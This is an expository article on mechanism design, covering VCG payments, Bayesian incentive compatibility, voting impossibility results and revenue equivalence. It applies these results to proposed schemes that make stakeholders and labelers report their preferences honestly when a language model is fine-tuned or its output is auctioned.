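# When realistic stakeholders break the guarantees of incentive-compatible alignment mechanisms

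## What the guarantees promise and what they assume

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for group decisions when participants have private information and may misreport it. A mechanism is a published rule that turns their reports into an outcome and, in some cases, payments. It is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting honestly.

A widely used AI system has many stakeholders, meaning the people, groups and organisations whose preferences about its behaviour count. They disagree, and if a developer asks them what they want, anyone who expects not to get their way has a reason to exaggerate. Some researchers therefore propose aligning AI systems with preferences collected through incentive-compatible mechanisms. A few of these mechanisms are designed for language models.

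The proofs behind these proposals are mostly about fifty years old. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the other main results to between 1961 and 1981 and still treats them as the classical core of the field.

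### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to decide whether its medical assistant should answer questions about medication doses directly or refer users to a pharmacist. Of the three stakeholders, a patients' association would gain 30 from direct answers, a rural clinic would gain 20, and a poison centre would lose 40 because it expects overdoses. These are amounts of money relative to referral, which counts as 0 for everyone.

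Each figure is private, so the developer cannot look it up. Economists call it the stakeholder's type. A report is whatever the stakeholder tells the developer, true or not. An outcome rule turns the reports into a decision, and a payment rule turns them into charges. The standard theory also assumes quasi-linear utility, which means that a stakeholder's well-being equals the value of the outcome minus the money paid. It places no limit on what stakeholders can pay and treats them as neutral toward risk.

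One obvious rule is to add up the reports and answer directly if the total is above zero. Here the total is 30 + 20 − 40 = 10, so the decision is yes. Without payments, though, the poison centre has reason to report −1,000, and the patients' association has reason to respond with an even larger positive number. Charging supporters the amount they report doesn't help much. If the association reported its true value of 30, it would pay 30 and gain nothing overall, so it would try to guess the lowest report that still produces a yes.

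The pivotal mechanism charges a participant only when that participant's report changes the decision, and the charge equals the net loss this causes the others. Without the association, the total is 20 − 40 = −20, so the decision would be no. The association's report changes it to yes, which leaves the other two worse off by a net 20, so the association pays 20. Without the clinic, the total is −10, so the decision would again be no, and the clinic pays 10. The poison centre pays nothing because the decision is yes with or without its report.

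The association can't do better by misreporting. The other two reports add up to −20, so any report above 20 produces a yes and a charge of 20, which leaves the association with 30 − 20 = 10. Any report below 20 produces a no, no charge and a payoff of 0. Reporting 300 therefore gives the association the same payoff as reporting 30, and reporting 15 loses it 10. Its report affects whether the decision is yes or no, but not the charge for a yes.

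The same reasoning works for any reports the others might make. If their reports add up to a negative number, the association can get a yes by paying the size of that sum. If they add up to a positive number, it gets a yes for free and could pay that sum to get a no. By reporting honestly, the association pays to change the outcome only when the change is worth the payment. The poison centre, for instance, could block direct answers by reporting −60, but it would then owe 50, the loss to the association and the clinic, to avoid a loss of 40.

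This is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which works for any number of outcomes. The outcome rule picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the total value that the others report for the chosen outcome. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the short proof that honesty is best. A participant's payoff is their value for the outcome minus their payment, which equals their own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that the participant cannot influence. The participant therefore wants the total of these values to be as large as possible, and an honest report lets the outcome rule find the largest total. In the pivotal version, the amount that the participant cannot influence is the highest total that the others could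 reach by themselves.

In the example, the mechanism also does not compensate participants who lose from its decision. The poison centre loses 40 and gets nothing. Nisan's proof that pivotal payments leave nobody with negative utility does not rule this out, because it covers only values that are never negative.

The other is a balanced budget. The developer collects 30 and cannot return it to the stakeholders without giving them a reason to misreport. If the three stakeholders share it equally, 10 each, the clinic gains by reporting 11 instead of 20. The decision is still yes and the clinic still pays 10, but the association's charge rises to 29, the total collected to 39 and the clinic's share to 13. If the developer instead gives all the money to the poison centre, the poison centre gains by reporting −49, which raises the total from 30 to 48. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes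 the general point that sharing the surplus destroys the incentive to be honest and wasting it is inefficient.

### Honesty whatever the others do, and honesty on average

The pivotal mechanism is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), which means that honest reporting is a best strategy for each participant whatever the others report. This is a strong property because a stakeholder needs no opinion about who else is taking part, what they want or whether they are lying.

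The definition compares a participant's honest report with the other reports it could make while everyone else's stay fixed, so it doesn't cover what several participants might achieve together. It also requires only that honesty be at least as good as any lie. The association loses nothing by reporting 300, so the mechanism gives it no reason to avoid that lie.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker. It requires only that honesty be each participant's best strategy on average, over the types the others might have, when the others are honest too. The usual version also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each type is.

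A small auction shows the difference. Alice and Bob bid for one item, and each has a private value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their bid, so a bidder who bids their full value gains nothing by winning. Suppose Bob bids half his value. If Alice bids x, for x up to 1/2, she wins whenever Bob's value is below 2x, which has probability 2x. If her value is a, her expected gain is 2x(a − x), which is largest at x = a/2. So if each expects the other to bid half their value, each does best by doing the same. These strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is best on average against the others' strategies.

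Suppose Alice and Bob now report their values, and the auctioneer enters half of each report as a bid. Honest reporting is now best on average, so the new auction is Bayesian incentive compatible, but it isn't strategyproof. If Alice's value is 0.8 and Bob has reported 0.2, she pays 0.4 by reporting honestly, when a report of 0.21 would have won the item for 0.105.

This trick works in general and is called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of a mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which participants report their types, that has honest reporting as an equilibrium and produces the same outcomes and payments. The direct mechanism is strategyproof if the original equilibrium was in dominant strategies, and Bayesian incentive compatible if it was a Bayesian equilibrium. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, states the principle for auctions: for any workable auction,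 there is a direct one that gives the seller and every bidder the same expected utility as the original. In the proof, as in the Alice and Bob story, the designer works out what each type would have done in the original game and does it on the participant's behalf. Anyone who gained by lying to the designer could have gained in the original game by playing as some other type.

The principle lets theorists search for the best mechanism only among honest direct ones. It doesn't guarantee that people will end up in the good equilibrium, because worse equilibria may also exist, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

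A designer would settle for the weaker property mainly because it allows more mechanisms. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a Bayesian relative of the VCG mechanism whose payments add up to zero, so the developer would not have to decide what to do with the 30. But some participants would rather stay out once they know their own types, so the mechanism works only where participation is compulsory.

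A third version of honesty, truthfulness in expectation, applies to mechanisms that use chance. It holds if honest reporting maximises a participant's average payoff over the mechanism's own random draws. Suppose the developer replaces the association's charge of 20 with a coin toss between 0 and 40. The average charge is still 20, so a risk-neutral association, which values a gamble at its average, should still report 30. One that wants to avoid a possible payoff of 30 − 40 = −10 might prefer to report 15 and be sure of 0. Nisan contrasts truthfulness in expectation with truthfulness in the universal sense, which requires every rule the random draw might select to be strategyproof by itself, and observes that the difference matters when participants are not risk neutral.

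### What honesty costs without payments

Many people would object to charging a poison centre or a patients' association for having a say, and a vote avoids that. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, and in the example it gives the same answer, two votes to one. But it doesn't measure how much anyone cares, so the vote would still be two to one if the poison centre stood to lose 400.

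With three options, the vote is no longer even strategyproof. Suppose the assistant can answer directly, answer with a warning, or refer. Five stakeholders each vote for one option, and a tie goes to referral. Two vote for referral and two for the warning. The fifth likes direct answers best, the warning next and referral least. If the fifth votes honestly, the warning and referral tie, so the result is the fifth's worst option. If the fifth votes for the warning instead, the warning wins by three votes to two.

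The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite always wins, if the rule involves no chance or payments, at least three outcomes can win, and participants may rank them in any order. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) also proved a broader result that no nontrivial game without chance can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences.

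Adding chance to a voting rule helps a little. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) shows that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over schemes that each either depend on only one person or can produce only two of the options. For example, a developer could pick a stakeholder at random and adopt that stakeholder's favourite. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but a compromise that everyone ranks second could never win.

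Mechanisms with payments can avoid the theorem because it requires that any ranking of outcomes be possible. When money is involved, an outcome is a decision together with a set of charges, and quasi-linear utility rules out most rankings of those outcomes. Nobody prefers paying more for the same decision, and the amount a stakeholder would pay to switch from one decision to another doesn't depend on how much it has already paid. Quasi-linearity is why a strategyproof mechanism that isn't a dictatorship can exist in this setting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says plainly that dominant-strategy mechanisms cannot achieve much outside quasi-linear environments.

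The other way out is to restrict preferences over the options themselves. Suppose stakeholders must choose how cautious the assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The developer collects the favourites and adopts the median. With favourites of 2, 3 and 9, the median is 3. The stakeholder at 9 cannot raise it by reporting 10, and the stakeholder at 2 can change it only by reporting something above 3, which moves the median further from 2. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents a family of generalised median rules that are strategyproof on such preferences, together with Moulin's theorem about them, as a way out for systems that learn from human feedback. These rules require no payments. But a stakeholder who thinks a vague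 half-answer is worse than either a full answer or a refusal has two peaks, and the argument fails for that stakeholder.

### How little freedom the payments leave

A developer that dislikes the pivotal charges has little room to design better ones if it keeps the same outcome rule. In the example, suppose the clinic's and the poison centre's reports stay fixed at a total of −20. In any strategyproof scheme, the association's charge can depend on its own report only through the decision, since otherwise the association could misreport to get the same decision at a lower charge. That leaves one charge for yes and one for no. The association must prefer yes if its true value is above 20 and no if it is below 20, so the charge for yes must exceed the charge for no by 20. The developer can raise or lower both charges by the same amount, which may depend on the others' reports, but it can't change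 them in any other way.

Nisan proves this uniqueness of payments for every strategyproof outcome rule, provided the possible values form a connected set (one without gaps). For rules that pick the outcome with the highest total value, Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that only VCG payments work whenever any set of values can be changed smoothly into any other. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had shown this earlier for a much larger range of possible preferences. With gaps, other payments can also work. If the association's value could only be 10 or 30, for example, any difference between 10 and 30 would do. Holmström regarded the theorem as bad news because it means that the failure of VCG payments to add up to zero can't be avoided.

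Revenue equivalence is the corresponding result for expected payoffs. *Auctions* (Rasmusen 2006) states it for risk-neutral bidders whose private values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If two auctions both give the item to the bidder with the highest value, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing in either, then each type of bidder has the same expected payoff in both auctions, and so does the seller. Myerson's version allows bidders' values to come from different distributions. In that version, the seller's expected payoff depends only on who gets the item for each combination of values and on the expected payoff of each bidder's lowest type.

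When Alice and Bob bid in a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. This is the pivotal mechanism applied to the sale of one item, so both bid their true values, and the seller receives the lower value. The chance that the lower value exceeds x is (1 − x)², and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1/3. In the first-price auction, each bids half their value, so the seller receives half of the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the seller again receives 1/3 on average.

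Average revenue is the same in any auction where the bidder with the higher value wins and a bidder with value 0 pays nothing. A bidder with value v who behaves like someone with value z wins with probability z and makes some average payment P(z), so the expected gain is zv − P(z). For behaving like oneself to be best, this gain has to peak at z = v, so P must rise at rate v there. Since a bidder with value 0 pays nothing, P(v) = v²/2, whatever the auction's other rules. In both the first-price and second-price auctions, the bidder wins with probability v and then pays v/2, exactly in the first-price auction and on average in the second-price one. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, each bidder bids v²/2. The average of v²/2 across values from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the seller collects 1/3 on average from two bidders.

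To earn more, the seller has to change who gets the item. Nisan's example is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, which raises 5/12 on average but sometimes leaves the item unsold.

The two auctions also raise equal revenue only on average. If Alice's value is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, the second-price auction raises 0.1 and the first-price auction raises 0.45. If Bob's value is 0.8 instead, they raise 0.8 and 0.45. Bidders in the first-price auction know in advance what they will pay if they win, while bidders in the second-price auction don't, and this uncertainty matters to any bidder who isn't risk-neutral.

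The ascending clock auction, where the price climbs until only one bidder remains, is a closer match to the second-price auction. A plan to leave the clock at a price of 0.6 wins against the same rivals, and at the same price, as a sealed bid of 0.6. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, describes the two auctions as strategically equivalent, provided bidders on the clock use only such cut-off plans and do not react to one another along the way. This equivalence holds for each combination of plans, not just on average. The dominant strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value or, in the sealed-bid auction, to bid that value. Rasmusen adds that this doesn't depend on risk neutrality as long as bidders know their own values. Laboratory subjects nonetheless find the dominant strategy much more often in the clock auction.

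### Which assumptions do the work

Values are private when each stakeholder's value depends only on that stakeholder's own information. Despite the name, a stakeholder with private values can care about other people. The poison centre's −40 is entirely about what strangers will read, a preference that *Aggregation* calls "nosy", and the pivotal mechanism handles it without trouble. The assumption rules out a stakeholder who would change its own figure on learning what another one knows.

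Myerson uses a painting to distinguish two kinds of private information. Other bidders may not know how much someone enjoys looking at the painting, or they may not know that someone has discovered it is a copy. Learning that it is a copy would change what they are willing to pay. If the poison centre's −40 is based on overdose records that the patients' association hasn't seen, the two have interdependent values, and most of the standard results no longer apply.

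Independence is the separate assumption that one stakeholder's value gives no information about another's. Revenue equivalence requires it, but strategyproofness doesn't.

The table shows what each guarantee needs before it describes how real stakeholders would behave. Two columns have the same entry in every row. Every result covers one participant changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and predicts behaviour only if the participants can find the strategy in question.

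| Guarantee | Risk neutrality | Unlimited funds | Independent private values | Separate action | Recognising the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategyproofness of the pivotal mechanism | No, if stakeholders know their own values | Yes | Private, but not independent | Yes | Yes |
| Truthfulness in expectation | Yes | Yes | Private, but not independent | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian incentive compatibility | Yes | Yes | Both, in the standard constructions | Yes | Yes, and expecting others to be honest |
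| Uniqueness of payments | No | Yes | Private, but not independent | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue equivalence | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Revelation principle | No | No | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalence of second-price and ascending auctions | No | No | Private, but not independent | Yes | Yes |

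## Mechanisms proposed for aggregating preferences over AI behaviour

The standard way to align a language model with people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps. First, labelers compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The developer then uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any reply. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

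Theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a labeler's chance of choosing one reply over another depends on how much more they value it. If the difference in value is 0.4, they choose the reply they value more about 60% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95% of the time. The developer can therefore infer how strongly labelers feel from how consistently they choose. But a labeler who only slightly prefers direct answers about medication doses can exaggerate that preference by choosing the direct answer every time.

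### Why labelers gain by exaggerating

Some training methods add up or average the preferences that labelers report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-person example of how a labeler can gain by misreporting. Reply A is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while reply B is worth 3/4 to the first labeler and nothing to the second. Honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 3/4, so the model learns to produce A. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike the feature of A that appeals to the second. This lowers the first labeler's reported value for A to 0 and A's total to 1/2, so B wins. The first labeler now gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, but the two labelers' combined value falls from 1 to 3/4.

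Pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward model has a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work that found such pooling amounts to a Borda count when labelers differ in ways the developer can't see. In a Borda count, an option earns a point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks below it, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

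*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is hard to avoid without payments. In its model, several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, share one language model, which a provider fine-tunes (trains further) for them. Each group reports its size and a reward model. A group's value for the finished language model is the average reward of the model's replies, multiplied by the group's size. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total value minus a penalty for distance from the original model.

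If the provider charges nothing, a group that values all replies equally has no reason to lie. Any other group that values its least favourite reply above 0 can gain by reporting a lower value for it, whatever the others report, because this makes the replies it prefers more likely. A group that values its least favourite reply at 0 can't do this, because rewards can't be negative in this setting. For that case, Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is still suboptimal if the penalty is smooth and a further condition holds, and they argue that the condition very probably does hold. All these results assume that the trained model keeps some chance of producing every reply.

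For example, suppose a medical assistant has two possible replies, a direct answer and a referral, and the original model gives each half the time. A patients' association values direct answers at 1 and referrals at 0.5, and a poison centre has the opposite values. The provider measures distance from the original model by KL divergence, the usual choice in RLHF, and gives it a weight of 0.5. The best model then gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e raised to its total reported reward divided by 0.5. With honest reports, both replies total 1.5, so the probabilities stay equal and the association gets 0.75 on average. If the association reports 0 for referrals, the totals become 1.5 for direct answers and 1 for referrals. The chance of a direct answer rises to 73%, the association's average value rises to 0.87, and the poison centre's falls to 0.63.

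### Charging groups for their influence on training

The obvious remedy is a VCG payment, but the penalty in the training objective isn't any participant's value, so the ordinary formula doesn't fit. Sun and colleagues solve this by counting the penalty together with the other groups' values. Let W be the total reported value of all groups except group i, minus the penalty. Group i then pays

W(model trained without i) − W(model trained with everyone).

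In the example, W is 0.81 for a model trained on the poison centre's report alone and 0.75 for the model trained on two honest reports, so the association pays the difference, 0.06. If the association exaggerates its report, W for the model trained on both reports falls to 0.58 and the payment rises to 0.23. Exaggerating therefore gains the association 0.12 in value, which is less than the 0.17 it adds to the payment.

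Sun and colleagues prove that this charge makes honest reporting of size and rewards a dominant strategy, and that no honest group ends up with negative utility. The second guarantee, like Nisan's version, requires that values are never negative, so it doesn't cover a group that the finished model would harm. The method also requires an objective that sums over groups, which rules out, for example, training to benefit whichever group is worst off.

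The provider has little choice about what to charge. When group sizes are public, the possible reward models form a connected set, so Nisan's uniqueness result applies directly. When sizes are private, the set has gaps because sizes are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues connect the cases of different sizes through a group that values every reply equally, since that group's size doesn't affect training. Uniqueness then holds as long as small changes in reports cause only small changes in the trained model, as they do with the KL penalty. So any strategyproof payment rule that never pays groups must charge at least as much as the VCG-style rule in every case.

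Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation because each one requires training another model without the group in question. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can reuse models saved partway through the main training run, which takes little extra computation but gives up the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the provider paying some groups.

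Measurement error weakens the guarantee only a little. If the provider's estimate of a group's reward is within ε of the true value for every reply, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. For example, if ε is 0.01, a group of ten can gain at most 0.2. If the group's favourite reply gives each member a reward of 1, the most it could get from any model is 10.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the first, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted high-quality ones. Software reward models represented the groups, which either overstated their size or exaggerated how far their preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies benefited the group that told them unless the mechanism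 imposed charges, in which case honesty was best. The theorem already guarantees that honesty is best under the charges for the finite set of models that the experiments compared. The experiments show that the lies work on a real language model, but because the groups were simulated, they don't show how people would respond to the charges.

The proof assumes quasi-linear utility and treats each group as a single participant that judges a language model by the average reward of its replies. Reporting preferences honestly is therefore best on average over the replies the model might produce. A hospital that gives rare bad replies more weight than an average would does not fit this description.

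### From token auctions to MOSAIC

Auctions for influence over a language model's output go back to *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the token auction. The intended users were advertisers, such as an airline and a hotel that could share one generated advertisement. Language models write one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. In a token auction, each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid. One version averages the models' probabilities at each step, weighted by the bids. If the airline bids 3 and the hotel bids 1, and their models give "beach" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the weighted average is 0.3.

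Dütting and colleagues require that an advertiser pay more exactly when the result is closer to what it wants, and that if a higher bid helps it against some rival bids, it helps against all of them. This lets them avoid assuming that advertisers can put a value on every possible text. The weighted average meets both conditions, and it also has a counterpart to the second-price payment, based on the bid at which an advertiser begins to get a token it prefers. However, Dütting and colleagues treat only the bid as strategic. They assume that the submitted language models are truthful, because they think it implausible that anyone could steer a whole text by distorting the probabilities of individual tokens.

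Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) argue in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that advertisers can easily manipulate the token auction if they can misreport their models. They add that an advertiser might pay for every token of "for the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next token, its own name.

Their alternative, MOSAIC, works with whole replies:

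1. A language model generates a list of candidate replies to the user's question.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate.
3. The mechanism adds up the rewards and draws one candidate at random. Candidates with higher totals, and those that the platform's usual model would be more likely to give, have a better chance.
4. Each advertiser pays a charge calculated from the reports.

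As the list grows, the odds approach those of a language model fine-tuned on the advertisers' total reward with a KL penalty, without anyone having to train that model.

Plain VCG payments don't work here because nobody can compute the best language model, and even finding the best single reply is difficult. VCG guarantees that honest reporting is each participant's best strategy only if the outcome rule chooses the outcome with the highest total value. Suppose that, given honest reports, the search stops at a reply with a total value of 8 when another has a total of 10. An advertiser whose false report leads the search to the better reply gains 2.

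MOSAIC treats the list of candidate replies as fixed and computes their probabilities exactly, so its charges make honest reporting an advertiser's best strategy even if the list is poor. The charges follow from the kind of argument that determined average payments in the auctions between Alice and Bob. As an advertiser's reward for a reply rises, its expected utility must rise at a rate equal to that reply's probability.

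Suppose two candidate outputs would be equally likely without a certain advertiser. One mentions the advertiser's brand and is worth 1 to the advertiser, and the other is worth 0. If the platform gives the KL penalty a weight of 1, an honest report raises the chance of a mention to 73% and costs the advertiser 0.11, for an expected gain of 0.62. Reporting a value of 2 for the mention raises the chance to 88%, but the charge rises to 0.33 and the expected gain falls to 0.55.

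The charge depends only on the reports, so 27% of the time the honest advertiser pays 0.11 and gets no mention. Soumalias and colleagues state that strategyproofness holds in expectation, because the mechanism draws the reply at random. The proof therefore requires risk-neutral advertisers, and a risk-averse one might prefer to submit a different report.

MOSAIC has two other limits. First, an advertiser that dislikes some of the candidate replies may expect to lose by taking part, and staying away doesn't protect it, because the chosen reply might still hurt it. Soumalias and colleagues guarantee a non-negative expected gain only to advertisers with no negative rewards. Second, the best version of MOSAIC gives the generating model a short description written by each advertiser about itself. The proof that advertisers have an incentive to be honest applies only once the candidates exist,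 so it doesn't cover misleading descriptions. Soumalias and colleagues say that the descriptions should be factual and easy to verify.

MOSAIC was tested with Llama 2 on 50 invented user questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds. Twenty candidates generated with the descriptions nearly matched the estimate for the ideal model, and four did better than 20 generated without them. The mechanism used about as much computation as five ordinary queries. These are good results for speed and revenue, but the advertisers were language models with advertising instructions, so the experiment did not test whether real advertisers would report honestly.

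### Honest labels without payments

Advertisers expect to pay for influence, but a developer can't realistically charge everyone who labels replies, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a training method that needs no payments. In their model, each of k labelers compares n pairs of replies and has a reward function that is linear in known features, such as how direct a reply is. A dishonest labeler answers as if they had a different reward function.

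Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single labeler who misreports their preferences can reduce overall welfare almost to zero, when honest labels would have made it nearly as high as the model allows. In their example, the method maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. One labeler disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

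Strategyproof methods have a different problem, which is that with k labelers they achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training problem into a vote and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. Suppose each of five labelers has a favourite reply that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise reply is worth 0.99 to everybody. A rule that follows one labeler, fixed or drawn at random, achieves average welfare of 0.2 instead of 0.99. The other kind of strategyproof rule can produce only two particular replies, and both might be worthless.

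To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept approximate honesty. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds the reward weights that best explain each labeler's choices, known as the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). It then puts a confidence region around each estimate, with smaller regions for labelers who have compared more pairs. For every combination of weights that the regions allow, it takes the median weight of each feature across labelers. Finally, it scores each model by the least favourable set of medians and picks the model with the highest score.

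The median limits exaggeration for the same reason it did when stakeholders chose a level of caution. However, labelers might not realise that this makes honesty their best strategy.

Taking the median weight for each feature isn't enough to prevent misreporting if the features are linked. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature levels a model can achieve form a hyperrectangle, so the developer can set each feature to any level in its range without affecting the others. With perfect estimates, the best model then has each feature at its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the median weight, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The assumption fails if, for example, more direct answers are necessarily less cautious. A labeler might then misreport one weight to influence another feature.

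The algorithm has two main guarantees, both of which hold with high probability. Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labelers, and n is the number of pairs each labeler compares. A labeler's gain from misreporting is at most of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger if the labeler's comparisons cover the possible models poorly. Quadrupling n therefore halves this bound. The welfare loss compared with the best model is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again with a coverage factor on the second term. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second, so doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each labeler to keep the second term unchanged.

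The √(d/k) term comes from assuming that the median of the labelers' weights is close to their mean. That is reasonable when preferences are spread fairly evenly, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. Like the majority vote on the medical assistant, the median ignores how much the poison centre stands to lose, and adding more stakeholders with similar preferences wouldn't help.

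Kleine Buening and colleagues also compare honest and dishonest labelers by their average results, over two sources of randomness. A labeler's utility is the expected reward of the model's replies, which are random, and an honest labeler chooses between replies at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The researchers deliberately exclude labelers who look at their own random choices and then change some of them, because including them would confuse manipulation with correcting mistakes.

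*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) leaves aside the difficulty of estimating preferences, assumes that preferences are linear, and considers a model that only ever chooses between two replies. It shows that in this setting a developer can take a separate vote on each question without giving anyone a reason to lie. Random dictatorship is a special case, in which the model gives each reply with a probability equal to the share of participants who favour it. The developer doesn't have to pick a dictator at random, because the randomness of a single model's answers can have the same effect.

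Ordinary RLHF belongs to the same family if labelers always choose the reply they prefer, however slight the preference, and the training questions match those that users ask. The trained model then behaves on average like a labeler picked at random for each question. Each label shows only which reply the labeler prefers, so labelers can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. The failures that Kleine Buening and colleagues found arise when labels also carry information about the strength of preferences.

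Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, though. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can therefore achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They also calculated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies, the last from 2,387 people. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in all four, because none had such a lopsided pattern. On the language-model data, however, it still left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximised total welfare. The guarantee of honesty again concerns expected welfare over the model's random choices.

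### Comparisons, checkable answers and effort

The payment-based designs require detailed input from stakeholders. Sun and colleagues' groups submit complete reward models, and MOSAIC's advertisers score every candidate. Many people can't state their values as numbers, but they can say which of two options they prefer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) combines such comparisons with VCG payments. A planner asks each participant K carefully chosen questions, estimates the participants' costs from their answers, and uses the estimates to choose an outcome and set the payments.

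With high probability, a participant's gain from misreporting is at most an estimation error proportional to 1/√K. An honest participant's loss from taking part has the same bound. If the planner alternates between asking questions and choosing outcomes over T rounds, the total gain from misreporting grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average gain per round tends to zero. The proof assumes that costs are linear in known features and that participants answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with a known degree of consistency.

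Landolt and colleagues simulated households that sell flexibility in their heating and cooling to an electricity grid. After 1,000 comparisons, a household that exaggerated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 when payments equalled households' estimated costs, but at most 0.01 with VCG payments. The method of learning from comparisons is much the same as in RLHF, but the study did not involve a language model.

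*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proposes a mechanism that rewards participants with influence instead of money. In its main example, a navigation service asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested, fine-tunes its language model on the weighted average of their answers, and later learns from road sensors whether the road was congested. The service then reduces each driver's weight in proportion to the squared error of their answer.

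Scoring drivers by squared error gives them a reason to report their true beliefs. A driver who believes the chance of congestion is 60% minimizes their expected error by reporting 0.6, which gives an expected error of 0.24, compared with 0.4 for reporting 1. Hao and Duan contrast this with a cruder rule that gives a report a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the actual outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, an honest report of 0.6 would earn the same driver an average weight of 0.3, while a report of 0.8 would earn 0.6.

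Over T rounds, the total loss compared with always following the most accurate worker grows only as fast as √T. Under a median rule it can grow in proportion to T, because the median never gives the best worker full control. The proof that honesty is best assumes that workers want to maximise their expected total weight. It still holds if they care about some increasing function of that expected total, but not in general if they care about how their weight varies along the way. So honesty is again best on average, this time over the possible sensor readings.

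Alignment also faces a more basic limit because nothing like a traffic sensor, which can settle whether a road was congested, can settle whether a medical assistant should give doses directly. Hao and Duan's workers disagree about facts and want influence for its own sake, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' labelers disagree about what the model should do and try to change its behaviour.

Many paid labelers may not care much about the model and may be tempted to click through comparisons without reading them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats effort as something the labeler chooses and the company can't observe, so the payment scheme has to make the right level of effort worthwhile. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model effort and truthfulness together. They define three properties that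 a good scheme should have, including a version of Bayesian incentive compatibility. They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement but have not yet proved that it has these properties.

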